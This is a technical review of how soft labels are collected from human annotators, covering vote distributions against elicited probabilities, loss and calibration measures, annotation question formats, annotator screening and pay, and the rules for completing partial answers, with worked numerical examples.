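# Eliciting soft labels from human annotators: question formats, partial answers and effects on training

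## Hard labels, soft labels and how they are measured

A soft label is a probability distribution over categories, used in place of the single category a classifier usually learns from. Machine learning researchers use soft labels when the right category is uncertain, as with blurred photographs, ambiguous sentences, or skin lesions that dermatologists disagree about. The probabilities come from annotators, people who sort items into a fixed list of categories, often for pay through a crowdsourcing website.

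A photograph 32 pixels wide might show a boxy vehicle that could be a truck or a car. An annotator who thinks it is 60% likely to be a truck and 40% likely to be a car, but may give only one answer, will answer "truck". The dataset then holds a hard label, which puts all its probability on one category. A sharp picture of a truck would get the same label, so the dataset loses both the annotator's uncertainty and the fact that a car was a reasonable second guess while a frog was not.

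### Two routes to a soft label

Suppose M annotators look at image x. One route takes a single hard label from each of them and counts. If annotator m picks category $y^m$, the probability of category k is the share of annotators who picked it:

$$P_{\text{vote}}(k \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[y^m = k]$$

The bracketed term equals 1 when annotator m chose k and 0 otherwise. The result is a vote distribution. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, took the other route. Each annotator states a probability $p_k^m$ for the categories, and the researchers average the statements into an elicited soft label:

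$$P_{\text{elicited}}(k \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^m$$

Four people might put the chance of a truck at 90%, 60%, 60% and 30%, with the rest on car. Three of them would vote for truck, so the vote distribution gives truck 75%, while the average of their probabilities gives it 60%. A majority vote gives a hard label, with truck at 100%.

If every annotator is certain, each $p_k^m$ is 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the others. The bracket in the first formula takes the same values, so the two formulas agree, and with only one annotator both give a hard label. They differ when individual annotators are unsure. Collins and colleagues give an extreme case in which every annotator is 51% sure of one category and 49% sure of another. The votes are unanimous, but the elicited soft label is 51/49. Votes reflect doubt only to the extent that it leads different people to choose different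 answers. Elicited soft labels depend on people's ability to put sensible numbers on their doubt, and one person's "50%" may not mean the same as another's.

### Where the spread comes from

Different causes can produce the same 75/25 split between annotators. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a measurement and separates several causes, which fall roughly into three groups. The item may be ambiguous, as in "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where either the bird or the cage could be the one that talks. Annotators may hold different but stable views, so that one person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does. Annotators may also make mistakes because they are tired or lack the knowledge the task needs. There is some reason to train a model to reproduce the first two kinds of variation, but very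 little reason to train it to reproduce the third.

In the simplest version of their model, the tendency of annotator i to label item j correctly on occasion t is a sum:

$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ stands for the item's true label, $\beta_j$ for its difficulty, $\rho_i$ for the annotator's lasting habits and $\sigma_{ijt}$ for the circumstances at the time. For subjective tasks, the model has another term, $\delta_{ij}$, for the annotator's own reading of the item.

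Distinguishing annotation errors from real disagreement takes more than one round of labels. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four annotators label 500 items of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The annotators wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed. They upheld 88.57% of their own label-explanation pairs, but 37.6% of the items had at least one pair that the annotator who wrote it no longer upheld. After those pairs were removed, the items still averaged 1.5 different labels each, so error did not account for all the disagreement. Some annotators may have changed their minds because they were persuaded by other people's explanations,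 which they read alongside their own. The items also came from a pool that earlier researchers had chosen for its disagreement, so ordinary data should contain fewer such cases.

Chew and colleagues fitted their model to these labels and found that the largest source of variation depended on what they counted as an error. When an error meant any label that differed from the consensus, items varied most (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale), followed by annotators (0.30) and occasions (0.22). When an error meant a label that its own author later rejected, nearly all the variation was between annotators (1.19, compared with 0.05 for items). Four annotators are too few to estimate the variation between annotators precisely, but the reversal is large.

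Task design also adds to the spread of votes. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) lists vague instructions, interface layout and finer rating scales among the causes. It also cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A vote distribution combines all these sources of variation, and collecting more votes does not separate them.

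### The CIFAR-10H votes

CIFAR-10H is the best-known dataset of vote distributions for images. It covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) built it in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* and used it to train classifiers that generalised better than ones trained on hard labels.

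*Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) gives the fullest account of the procedure. The researchers recruited about 2,570 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each $1.50 for roughly 15 minutes. Participants saw each image enlarged from 32 to 160 pixels a side and clicked one of ten labels arranged around it, as quickly and accurately as possible. The label positions varied between participants. They first practised on three blocks of 20 images, repeating any block on which they scored below 75%. Each participant then labelled 200 images, 20 per category, with an obvious image after every 20 as an attention check. The researchers excluded the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks.

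That left 511,400 single labels, a mean of 51 per image (between 47 and 63). The average participant matched the official CIFAR-10 label 95% of the time, though the share of participants who matched it ranged from 0% to 100% across images. Participants agreed almost completely on most images. They most often confused dogs with cats, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks.

Much of the uncertainty in CIFAR-10H comes from missing detail in small pictures, which makes the dataset a simpler case than offensive language, where people's values differ. The practice rounds also screened out annotators who kept disagreeing with the official labels. Because 51 votes are only a sample, the vote shares have sampling error. If 62% of all people would choose a category, its share among 51 of them has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and a category that 1% of people would choose gets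 no votes about 60% of the time.

### Training on a soft target

A classifier outputs a probability $q_k$ for each category, and training adjusts it to make a loss small. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For each category, take the logarithm of the model's probability, weight it by the probability $p_k$ in the label, add up the results and reverse the sign:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

The loss has only one nonzero term with a hard label, and it keeps falling as the model's probability for that category approaches 1. With a soft label, every category that at least one annotator chose contributes to the loss, which is smallest when q equals p. Peterson and colleagues argue for soft targets on the grounds that the majority label is the best possible target only if the true probability of every other category is zero.

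*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) gives a typical split for a sentence pair, with 62% of people answering entailment, 25% neutral and 13% contradiction. The table uses natural logarithms to score two model outputs for that pair, one that matches the split and one that is more confident.

| Measure | Output 0.62 / 0.25 / 0.13 | Output 0.90 / 0.07 / 0.03 |
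|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy against the hard label | 0.478 | 0.105 |
| Cross-entropy against the human split | 0.908 | 1.186 |
| Entropy of the output | 0.908 | 0.386 |
| KL divergence from the human split | 0 | 0.278 |
| Brier score against the human split | 0 | 0.121 |
| Wasserstein distance, all categories 1 apart | 0 | 0.280 |

The hard label favours the confident output and the human split favours the matching one.

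### Measures of spread and distance

**Entropy** measures how spread out a single distribution is, as $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. It is 0 for a hard label, 0.908 for the 62/25/13 split and 1.099 for an even three-way split. It does not depend on which category is most probable, so a model with the right entropy can still favour the wrong answer.

**KL divergence** is the part of the cross-entropy that remains after subtracting the entropy of the label:

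$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} = H(p,q) - H(p)$$

For the confident output, the divergence is 1.186 − 0.908 = 0.278. The order of the arguments matters. Putting the human distribution first penalises a model heavily for giving almost no probability to a category that some people chose. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) prefer that order for this reason in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They also state that, for a 60/30/10 split, the reverse divergence is smallest when the model puts everything on the first category. This is a mistake, because the reverse divergence is 0.51 there and 0 at a perfect match. The reverse order favours a single peak only when the model cannot reproduce the whole distribution.

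**The Brier score** adds up the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. For the confident output, that is 0.28² + 0.18² + 0.10² = 0.121. Like cross-entropy, it is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a model gets its best expected score only by predicting the true distribution.

**Wasserstein distance** is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If all three categories are 1 apart, moving the required 0.28 out of entailment gives a distance of 0.28. If they lie on a line with neutral in the middle, some of that probability moves two steps, and the distance is 0.38. Figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers space the categories the same way.

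**Entropy correlation** is the Pearson correlation, across a set of items, between the entropy of the human labels and the entropy of the model's outputs. A high value means that the model is least sure where people disagree most. Suppose four items have human entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A model with entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 gets a correlation of 0.99, although it is too confident on three of the four. The same four values in the order 0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 give −0.14. Label smoothing moves the same fixed share of probability from every hard label to all categories. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a paper on grading cyberbullying, points out that it therefore gives no information about which items people disagree on more.

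### Calibration error and the majority label

Calibration is the agreement between a model's probabilities and the frequencies they are supposed to match. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into M bins by the model's top probability, called its confidence, and compares mean confidence with accuracy in each bin $B_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

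If 100 predictions fall in one bin with a mean confidence of 0.90, the error is 0 when 90 of them are correct and 0.15 when 75 are.

A prediction normally counts as correct if it matches the majority label, which can make ECE misleading when people disagree. If 100 sentence pairs each split people 62/25/13 and a model outputs exactly those probabilities, its top category always matches the majority label. Its accuracy is therefore 1.00 but its confidence is 0.62, which gives an ECE of 0.38 and makes the model look badly underconfident. A model that puts 0.99 on the majority category has an ECE of 0.01, even though 38% of people would choose a different category.

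Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, made this argument and tested it on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 labels each. They scored an "oracle" that outputs the human vote distribution itself. Its accuracy was 1.00, but its ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task. Temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's output scores by one fitted number, cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but the model's average distance from the human distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

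Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels can even worsen calibration against the true label distribution. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a toy problem in which one of three clusters of points has labels split 70/30. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels lowered the ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% against labels drawn at random from the true distribution.

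*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two interpretations of a model's probability: the chance that its answer is right, and the share of people who would give that answer. Majority-label ECE is still a meaningful test of the first, which is useful for deciding when a system should decline to answer. It is a misleading test of the second, because a model that reproduces the human split will match the majority more often than its confidence implies.

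For the second reading, Baan and colleagues proposed comparing the model with people on each item by the difference in entropy, whether the categories come in the same order, and the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). Kohli keeps the bins but compares the model's probability for each category with the average human share. The choice of measure can reverse which training method scores better. In Kohli's experiments on ChaosNLI, training on hard labels gave the better majority-label ECE (0.036 against 0.098), but training on soft labels did better on all four measures that use the human distribution. Collins and colleagues evaluate on soft labels, but their calibration score counts the top human category as the correct answer, so the same objection applies.

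## Ways of asking an annotator for a distribution

An annotation form may accept a single click or ask for a number for every category, and the same opinion produces a different label in each case. To compare the formats, suppose one annotator is labeling the picture of the small boxy vehicle described earlier, with the ten CIFAR-10 categories as possible answers. The annotator thinks it is 65% likely to be a truck, 25% likely to be an automobile and 10% likely to be a ship (the grey patch underneath could be water), and has ruled out airplane and the six animals. Few people think in such exact numbers, but assuming them lets us see what information each format loses.

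### One label, with or without a confidence

The simplest format, which Peterson and colleagues used for CIFAR-10H, shows the annotator a picture and ten category buttons and accepts one click. A click on "truck" gives a hard label, so a distribution can only come from combining the clicks of several annotators.

Many forms add a confidence rating. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people judge whether a sentence follows from a text or a picture, asked for a label, a written reason and a rating from 1 (not confident at all) to 6 (very confident). To turn such a rating into a probability, somebody has to decide what probability each point stands for. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) converted ratings of 1 to 5 on tweets about Covid vaccines into probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. They tried several scales and kept the one that produced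 the best classifiers, so an annotator who chose 1 did not necessarily mean 60%. The scale also cannot express confidence below 60%, although with four categories a best guess can be barely more than 25% likely.

Even an exact confidence doesn't show which other categories the annotator thought likely. If the annotator enters "truck, 65%", Wu and colleagues' rule divides the other 35% evenly among the remaining nine categories, so automobile and frog get 3.9% each. They therefore allowed an optional second label, which receives all the remaining probability, so adding "automobile" gives truck 65% and automobile 35%. In the vaccine data, the second labels came from a later round with different annotators, so the two labels in a pair don't always come from the same person. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) also keeps the hard label and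 adds a single piece of information, partly because annotators often find it hard to give exact probabilities.

People use confidence scales differently, and Wu and colleagues tried to correct for this in two steps. The first combines the stated confidence c with an equal starting probability for each of C categories:

$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)(C-1)}$$

For c = 0.65 and ten categories, the result is 17%, because the formula treats the confidence as new evidence rather than as a final probability. The second step uses the annotator's record. If the annotator says "truck" on 90% of the images that colleagues call trucks and on 10% of the others, the probability returns to 65%. A worse record would leave it lower. The method treats agreement with colleagues as a sign of reliability, so it will rate a group of annotators as reliable even if they all make the same mistake.

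### Several labels without numbers

Chung, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, tried four formats on photographs of faces, with five possible answers running from negative to positive emotion. In one, annotators gave a single label. In another, they ticked every answer they considered possible, and each tick counted equally. In the vehicle example, ticks for truck, automobile and ship give 33% each. An annotator with the same opinion who thinks 10% is too unlikely to tick would produce 50/50, so the label depends partly on how likely each annotator thinks an answer must be to deserve a tick.

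*Incorporating Annotator Uncertainty into Representations of Discourse Relations* (2023) asked annotators to label how parts of a conversation relate to each other. They could select several labels, and then gave one confidence rating from 1 to 5 for the whole selection. Rating each label separately would have taken more effort. The single rating shows how sure the annotator is of the selection, but not how to divide the probability among the selected labels.

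A ranking also records the order of the annotator's answers. Chung and colleagues' form numbered the answers in the order in which people ticked them. The first got a weight of 5, the second 4 and the third 3, and dividing each weight by the total gives a probability. Ticking truck, automobile and ship in that order gives them 42%, 33% and 25%. The researchers chose these weights because they worked better than alternatives such as exponentially falling ones. But the weights don't come from the annotator, so somebody 98% sure of truck who ticks the same three categories in the same order gets the same label. Starting the weights at 10, to match the ten categories, would flatten the label to 37%, 33% and 30%. Ranking by click order is quick, but it can favour whichever answer a person noticed first, and people may not go back to correct the order.

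### Numbers for several labels

In the most detailed of Chung and colleagues' formats, annotators divided 100 tokens among the answers, and the form required the counts to add up to 100. Dividing each count by 100 gives the distribution, so the annotator's 65, 25 and 10 tokens reproduce the private opinion exactly. Researchers don't have to choose a numerical value for a tick or a rank afterwards, but annotators have to do the arithmetic, and changing one number means changing another.

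Collins and colleagues asked for fewer numbers. Their form, an example of the T2 format, has three parts:

1. a button for the most probable category, with a box for its probability;
2. an optional second category, also with a probability;
3. a checkbox beside every category that the image is "definitely not".

The researchers asked annotators for probabilities for at most two categories because about 77% of CIFAR-10H images had votes on only two. The probabilities did not have to add up to 100, since they were rescaled afterwards. For example, 80 and 40 would become 67 and 33.

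In the example, the annotator types 65 for truck and 25 for automobile, and ticks seven boxes to exclude other categories. The remaining 10% goes to ship, the only category left, and the resulting clamped label matches the annotator's private opinion. If the annotator forgets to tick the box for airplane, ship and airplane get 5% each. An unticked box can mean either that the annotator thinks the category is possible or that they did not bother to exclude it. People took a median of 32 seconds per image to fill in the form. Collins and colleagues have published the code, and reusing it requires a folder of images, a list of labels and a file that assigns images to batches.

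### A separate answer for every category

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) avoided asking for numbers because people are poorly calibrated when they have to state them. Their annotators looked at images of digits and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. The researchers preferred this to a list of tick boxes because survey research has found that people given a "select all that apply" list tend to take the first plausible option and think less about the rest, whereas requiring an answer for every option makes them consider each one.

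Pavlovic and colleagues counted a "yes" as 1, tried counting "unsure" as either 1 or 0.5, and divided each score by the total. If an annotator answers "yes" to truck and "unsure" to automobile and ship, counting "unsure" as 1 gives each category 33%, while counting it as 0.5 gives truck 50% and the other two 25% each. In digit labelling, an annotator who answers "no" to everything puts all the probability on an eleventh category, "not a digit".

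The division can hide an annotator's doubt. If an annotator answers "unsure" for truck and "no" for everything else, the soft label is 100% truck, because 0.5 divided by 0.5 is 1. The soft label reflects doubt only when it extends to at least two categories. The researchers also kept the share of "unsure" answers as a separate score, which preserves the doubt that the division removes.

### Bets and histograms

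Annotators can show how confident they are by choosing between bets. *Eliciting Confidence for Improving Crowdsourced Audio Annotations* (Méndez Méndez, Cartwright and colleagues, 2022) asked three groups whether ten-second mixtures of city sounds contained a jackhammer. The first group only answered yes or no. The second also stated their confidence, from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The third also made five choices per recording between a bonus if their answer was correct and a lottery for the bonus, with the lottery's chance of winning rising from 50% to 90%.

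People who want the bonus should keep their answer as long as they think it is more likely to be right than the lottery is to pay out. If an annotator says the vehicle is a truck, keeps that answer against the 50% and 60% lotteries, and takes the lottery from 70% upwards, the researchers would record the midpoint, 65%, as the annotator's confidence. For a "no", they subtract the confidence from 100%. One randomly drawn round decided the bonus, so every choice could matter. To make the lottery look fair, the researchers had participants stop a running clock, and participants won if the hundredths of a second were below the lottery's percentage. Only 44 of 2,000 sets of choices were inconsistent, switching back and forth between the answer and the lottery.

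Each set of bets covers one yes-or-no question, which suits sound recordings because several sources can be present at once. With ten mutually exclusive categories, an annotator would have to make up to 50 choices per picture, and the ten probabilities might not add up to 100%.

A histogram form shows a column for each category with buttons underneath. The annotator must stack all 100 markers, each worth 1%, before submitting. The resulting record is the same as with tokens, but the annotator can compare the heights of the columns while building them. This helps most when the categories have a natural order, as with the five emotions. Trucks and frogs have no such order, so the histogram's shape depends on how the designer arranged the columns. Collins and colleagues mention a histogram as a possible alternative to the typed numbers they used.

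The table collects the labels, in percent, that one opinion of 65/25/10 produces.

| Format | What the annotator enters | Truck | Automobile | Ship | Each other category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | Truck | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One label with a confidence | Truck, 65% | 65 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| The same with a second label | Truck, 65%, then automobile | 65 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All plausible labels | Three ticks | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
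| Ranking, weights 5, 4, 3 | Three ranks | 42 | 33 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 tokens | 65, 25 and 10 | 65 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Two labels and "definitely not" | 65, 25 and seven boxes | 65 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Yes/no/unsure, unsure = 1 | One yes, two unsure | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Yes/no/unsure, unsure = 0.5 | One yes, two unsure | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Bet on "truck" | Own answer twice, lottery three times | 65 | not asked | not asked | not asked |
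| Histogram | 100 markers | 65 | 25 | 10 | 0 |

The formats that recover 65/25/10 work because this annotator has exact numbers to report. An annotator with only a vague sense of "probably a truck" would have to make the numbers up.

### Asking what other people would say

Any of these forms can ask for the annotator's own opinion or for a prediction of other people's answers. Chung and colleagues wrote both versions for each of their four formats. Their instructions are summarized below.

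| Format | First person | Third person: "Imagine 100 crowd workers", each choosing one answer |
|---|---|---|
| One label | Choose the answer that fits best, as you see it | Choose the answer most of them would give |
| All plausible labels | Choose every answer you think possible | Choose every answer you expect them to give |
| Ranking | Order the possible answers from most to least plausible | Order the expected answers from most to least popular |
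| 100 tokens | Divide the tokens by how probable each answer is | Divide the tokens by how many workers would choose each answer |

The two columns elicit different quantities. In the first person, 65 tokens on "truck" mean that the annotator is 65% sure, while in the third person they mean that the annotator expects 65 out of 100 people to click "truck". If everybody held the same 65/25/10 opinion, the vote would be unanimous and the right third-person answer would be 100/0/0. Third-person framing is therefore a sensible way to estimate a vote distribution from fewer people, but a less obvious choice for measuring annotators' private doubt, which votes leave out.

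Collins and colleagues asked annotators for the most probable categories and their probabilities, but also told them to consider how 100 crowdsourced workers might respond. The probabilities in their dataset could therefore reflect an annotator's own doubt, a prediction of how others would vote, or some mixture, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

Third-person framing works badly when each annotator gives only a single label. If every annotator correctly predicts the majority's choice, they all give the same answer and the minority's choice is not recorded. Chung and colleagues also restrict their advice to tasks in which people disagree mainly because the item is ambiguous. People with strong political views may be bad at predicting how their opponents would label a speech, and a layperson has little idea how lawyers would label a court decision.

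### Instructions and checks

The more information a form requires, the more ways annotators can misunderstand it. Chung and colleagues put a quiz at the end of the instructions and discarded the data of anyone who failed. Méndez Méndez and colleagues had annotators practise on at least two recordings. The students in the study of discourse relations received written guidelines, played a quiz-like game and took part in a live group demonstration.

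Pavlovic and colleagues gave no examples of well-labelled uncertainty because annotators tend to imitate examples. The drawback is that each annotator must decide alone how much doubt warrants an "unsure". A quiz can at least check that annotators know how to use the form, without teaching them how ambiguous a picture should look.

Repeating items shows how stable annotators' answers are. Collins and colleagues gave each participant 27 images, two of them repeats. About 7% of people changed their most probable category the second time, and those who kept it changed its probability by 6% on average. Two repeats are too few to judge an individual, but across 248 participants they give a fair idea of the noise. The repeats came in the same session, so some people may have remembered their first answer.

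Attention checks use items on which every attentive person should agree. Pavlovic and colleagues inserted three clean digits and excluded anyone who got even one wrong. A careful person who slips on 2% of easy items would fail this strict check about 6% of the time, but would fail less than 0.1% of the time under the CIFAR-10H rule, which requires 75% correct on roughly ten obvious images.

Annotators' written explanations provide another check on their answers. When Chung and colleagues collected their reference distributions, they dropped answers that contradicted the annotator's explanation, such as a "positive" label for a face that the annotator described as upset. Two of the researchers independently read every explanation, which would be a lot of work for a large dataset.

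### Excluding people for disagreeing

Removing annotators who often disagree with the reference label can distort the vote distribution. Suppose 100 people label a batch of blurred vehicles whose reference label is truck. Seventy consistently see trucks and thirty consistently see automobiles, so the vote distribution is 70/30. If a researcher drops everyone below 75% accuracy, all thirty are removed and the votes become 100/0. Those thirty people may have been paying full attention, and their answers were the evidence that the pictures were ambiguous. The high agreement that remains does not show that the labels are good, because the filter created it.

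An agreement threshold does more damage when more of the items are ambiguous. An attentive annotator can disagree on every hard picture and still pass if most of the batch is clear, but the same threshold removes people for seeing a second interpretation when the batch was chosen for its ambiguity.

Collins and colleagues, whose batches contained mostly ambiguous images, looked for misuse of the form instead. They excluded anyone who, more than twice, entered a probability outside 0 to 100, marked one of their own top choices as "definitely not", or gave no probability for the most likely category. They counted accuracy below 75% against an annotator only if that person had already made one such error. The remaining annotators put the official label first about 84% of the time and among their top two 92% of the time, compared with 95% agreement in CIFAR-10H. Much of that gap probably comes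 from the harder images, so it can't be used to estimate how many dissenting annotators the gentler rule kept.

Some studies screen annotators by their approval rate on earlier tasks. Chung and colleagues accepted only workers with a rate above 97%, and Pavlovic and colleagues required at least 99%. If earlier employers rejected work for departing from the majority, these thresholds select people who tend to agree with the majority.

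### Pay

Detailed formats take longer, so a flat fee per task pays less per hour for them and gives annotators a reason to hurry through the formats that need the most thought. Chung and colleagues paid $1.20 for five faces in every format, which came to between $7.71 and $9.89 an hour. All of their formats also included a quiz and written reasons, and the time these took kept the differences in hourly pay small. Collins and colleagues paid by time, at $8 an hour with a possible bonus of up to $1. Pavlovic and colleagues' annotators earned about £15.65 an hour.

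Bonuses for correct answers need an answer key. Méndez Méndez and colleagues had one because they mixed the recordings themselves and knew which ones contained a jackhammer. For an inherently ambiguous picture, the nearest substitute is the majority answer, and paying people to match it would discourage the minority answers the researcher wants to collect. Méndez Méndez and colleagues also based the bonus only on the yes-or-no answer, even for the group that stated a confidence, so annotators lost no money by exaggerating their confidence. Some payment rules, such as a simple bet, do reward honest probabilities.

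### Hundreds of categories

Annotators can manage all these formats with ten categories, but ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000. A single label still works if the annotator can search for it, as do a confidence rating, a short ranking and two labels with probabilities. Formats that need an entry for every category don't work at that scale. Collins and colleagues say it is hard to imagine annotators marking every impossible category among hundreds or thousands, and the same applies to giving 1,000 yes/no/unsure answers or filling in a histogram with 1,000 columns.

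The usual solution is to shorten the list first. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) took the top five predictions of each of ten image classifiers, added the original label, and asked people which of these candidates the image contained. Only the most reasonable candidates went on to the final question. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) also drew its candidates from classifiers, but skipped the images on which all of them agreed with the original label, which left 24,889 of 50,000 images. Five people then judged each remaining image, with at most eight candidates on the screen. They answered "yes" if they were 95% sure the label was present, "no" if they were 95% sure it was absent, and "maybe" otherwise.

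With eight candidates, tokens and yes/no/unsure answers become practical again, but a category that no classifier proposed gets no probability. A "yes" also means something different for ImageNet than for digits, because a photograph can contain both a desk and a computer, and an annotator may be certain of both. Dividing by the total would then give each category 50%, the same label as for a single object that could be either one. A researcher who wants a soft label from such a form has to ask which category is the right one, or first separate out the images that show several objects.

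## Completing a partial answer: top-k labels, clamping and leftover probability

A classifier's training loss needs a probability for every category, but most annotation forms collect fewer. Collins and colleagues' form collects at most two, so the researcher must choose probabilities for the other eight CIFAR-10 categories. In their example, an annotator enters 70% for truck and 20% for automobile. The missing 10% is the leftover mass, and the rule for assigning it to categories is called redistribution. The same annotator might also tick "definitely not" for the six animals and leave airplane and ship blank.

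### Four ways to complete one answer

The completion function r takes the probabilities an annotator gave and returns one for each of the K categories, adding up to 1. Let S be the set of named categories whose numbers the researcher uses, and R the set of categories that share the leftover mass. Then

$$r(p)_k = \begin{cases} p_k & k \in S \\[4pt] \dfrac{1-\sum_{j \in S} p_j}{|R|} & k \in R \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

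Collins and colleagues varied both S and R. T1 uses only the most probable category and its number, while T2 uses the two most probable. Under uniform redistribution, R contains every category outside S, including any the annotator marked "definitely not". Under clamped redistribution, R excludes those categories. One completed form therefore gives four labels. The researchers released the T2 clamped labels, which use everything on the form, as the dataset CIFAR-10S.

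The table shows the four labels in percent, with their entropies. It also gives the cross-entropy loss and KL divergence under each label for one model prediction of 80% truck, 15.4% automobile, 2% each for airplane and ship, and 0.1% for each animal.

| Construction | Truck | Automobile | Airplane and ship, each | Animals, each | Entropy | Loss | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 uniform | 70 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.270 | 1.861 | 0.59 |
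| T1 clamped | 70 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.940 | 1.126 | 0.19 |
| T2 uniform | 70 | 20 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.010 | 1.146 | 0.14 |
| T2 clamped | 70 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.05 |

T1 uniform gives the six animals 20% between them, although the annotator ruled them all out. About three quarters of the model's loss under that label comes from the animals. T1 uniform is label smoothing with a strength that the annotator sets for each image. Spreading a third of a hard "truck" label's probability evenly over all ten categories produces the same 70% for truck and 3.33% for each other category.

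The choice of construction can determine whether a training step raises or lowers a category's score. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's score for a category is $q_k - p_k$, the model's probability minus the label's. For automobile, this is 0.154 − 0.033 = 0.121 under T1 uniform, so a training step lowers the score. Under either T2 label it is 0.154 − 0.20 = −0.046, so the step raises the score. For frog, T1 uniform moves the model's probability from 0.1% towards 3.33%, while both clamped labels move it towards zero. These effects are large for a single image, but in Collins and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the four constructions scored similarly.

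### Totals above and below 100%

When the two numbers add up to more than 100, rescaling changes T2 but not T1. If an annotator gives 80 to truck and 40 to automobile, T2 lowers truck to 67%. T1 doesn't use the 40, so truck stays at 80% and the other categories share 20%.

When the annotator's probabilities total less than 100%, the clamped rule can leave no category to receive the remainder. In the example, this would happen to the last 10% if the annotator had also ruled out airplane and ship. Rescaling then turns 70 and 20 into 78% and 22%. This is sensible if the annotator made an arithmetic mistake, but it discards some of their uncertainty if the missing 10% meant "something else, I don't know what".

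T1 clamped can also change which category has the highest probability. Suppose an annotator enters 45 for truck and 40 for automobile and rules out everything else. T1 clamped keeps the 45% for truck and assigns the remaining 55% to automobile, the only other category available, so the annotator's second choice becomes the most probable. T2 clamped rescales the same answer to 53% and 47%, which preserves the order.

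### A reserve for categories left open

Some annotators assign all 100% to their top one or two categories but don't rule out all the others. An annotator might enter 80 for truck and 20 for automobile, exclude the animals, and leave airplane and ship blank. This leaves no probability for airplane and ship, although the annotator didn't exclude them, which suggests that they are possible. Collins and colleagues therefore reserve a small amount of probability, γ, for the categories that the annotator neither named nor excluded. They do this only for clamped labels, because the uniform constructions ignore the exclusions.

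The researchers tried seven values of γ between 0 and 0.4 and chose 0.1 using validation data. The paper's description could mean either of two calculations. If γ is taken out of the annotator's total, truck gets 72%, automobile 18%, and airplane and ship 5% each. If γ is added to the total and the result is rescaled, truck gets 72.7%, automobile 18.2%, and airplane and ship 4.5% each. The difference is small, but anyone who wants to rebuild the labels exactly should follow the code that Collins and colleagues published with the data.

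Either way, γ creates a jump when the total reaches 100%. If an annotator enters 78 for truck and 20 for the second class, 2% is left over, so airplane and ship get 1% each and truck keeps its 78%. An annotator who enters 80 and 20 is slightly more confident, but ends up with about 72% for truck. The same reversal happens for any total between 90% and 100%. It happens because γ was chosen to benefit the trained classifier, so 10% is a useful amount of smoothing rather than an estimate of what people mean when they leave a box unticked.

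### What a blank means, and what a zero does

Uniform redistribution treats all the categories without a number as equally likely, so airplane and frog get the same probability. Clamped redistribution treats ticked categories as impossible and blank ones as possible and equally likely.

Researchers can instead treat a blank as 0, as in *CUB-S*, a later dataset by Collins, Barker and colleagues that covers features of birds in photographs, such as wing colour and beak shape. Annotators select the attributes that apply and give each a number from 0 to 100. A lazy annotator then produces labels that are too certain, rather than too spread out as under clamping. People tend to underrate possibilities they haven't listed, so the leftover probability may also be too small.

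When a label gives a category zero probability, every training step on the image pushes the model's probability for that category further down. The category adds no term to the cross-entropy, but the model's probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the category's score is $q_k - 0$, which is always positive. Recording a zero for a category the annotator didn't consider therefore trains the model to treat it as impossible.

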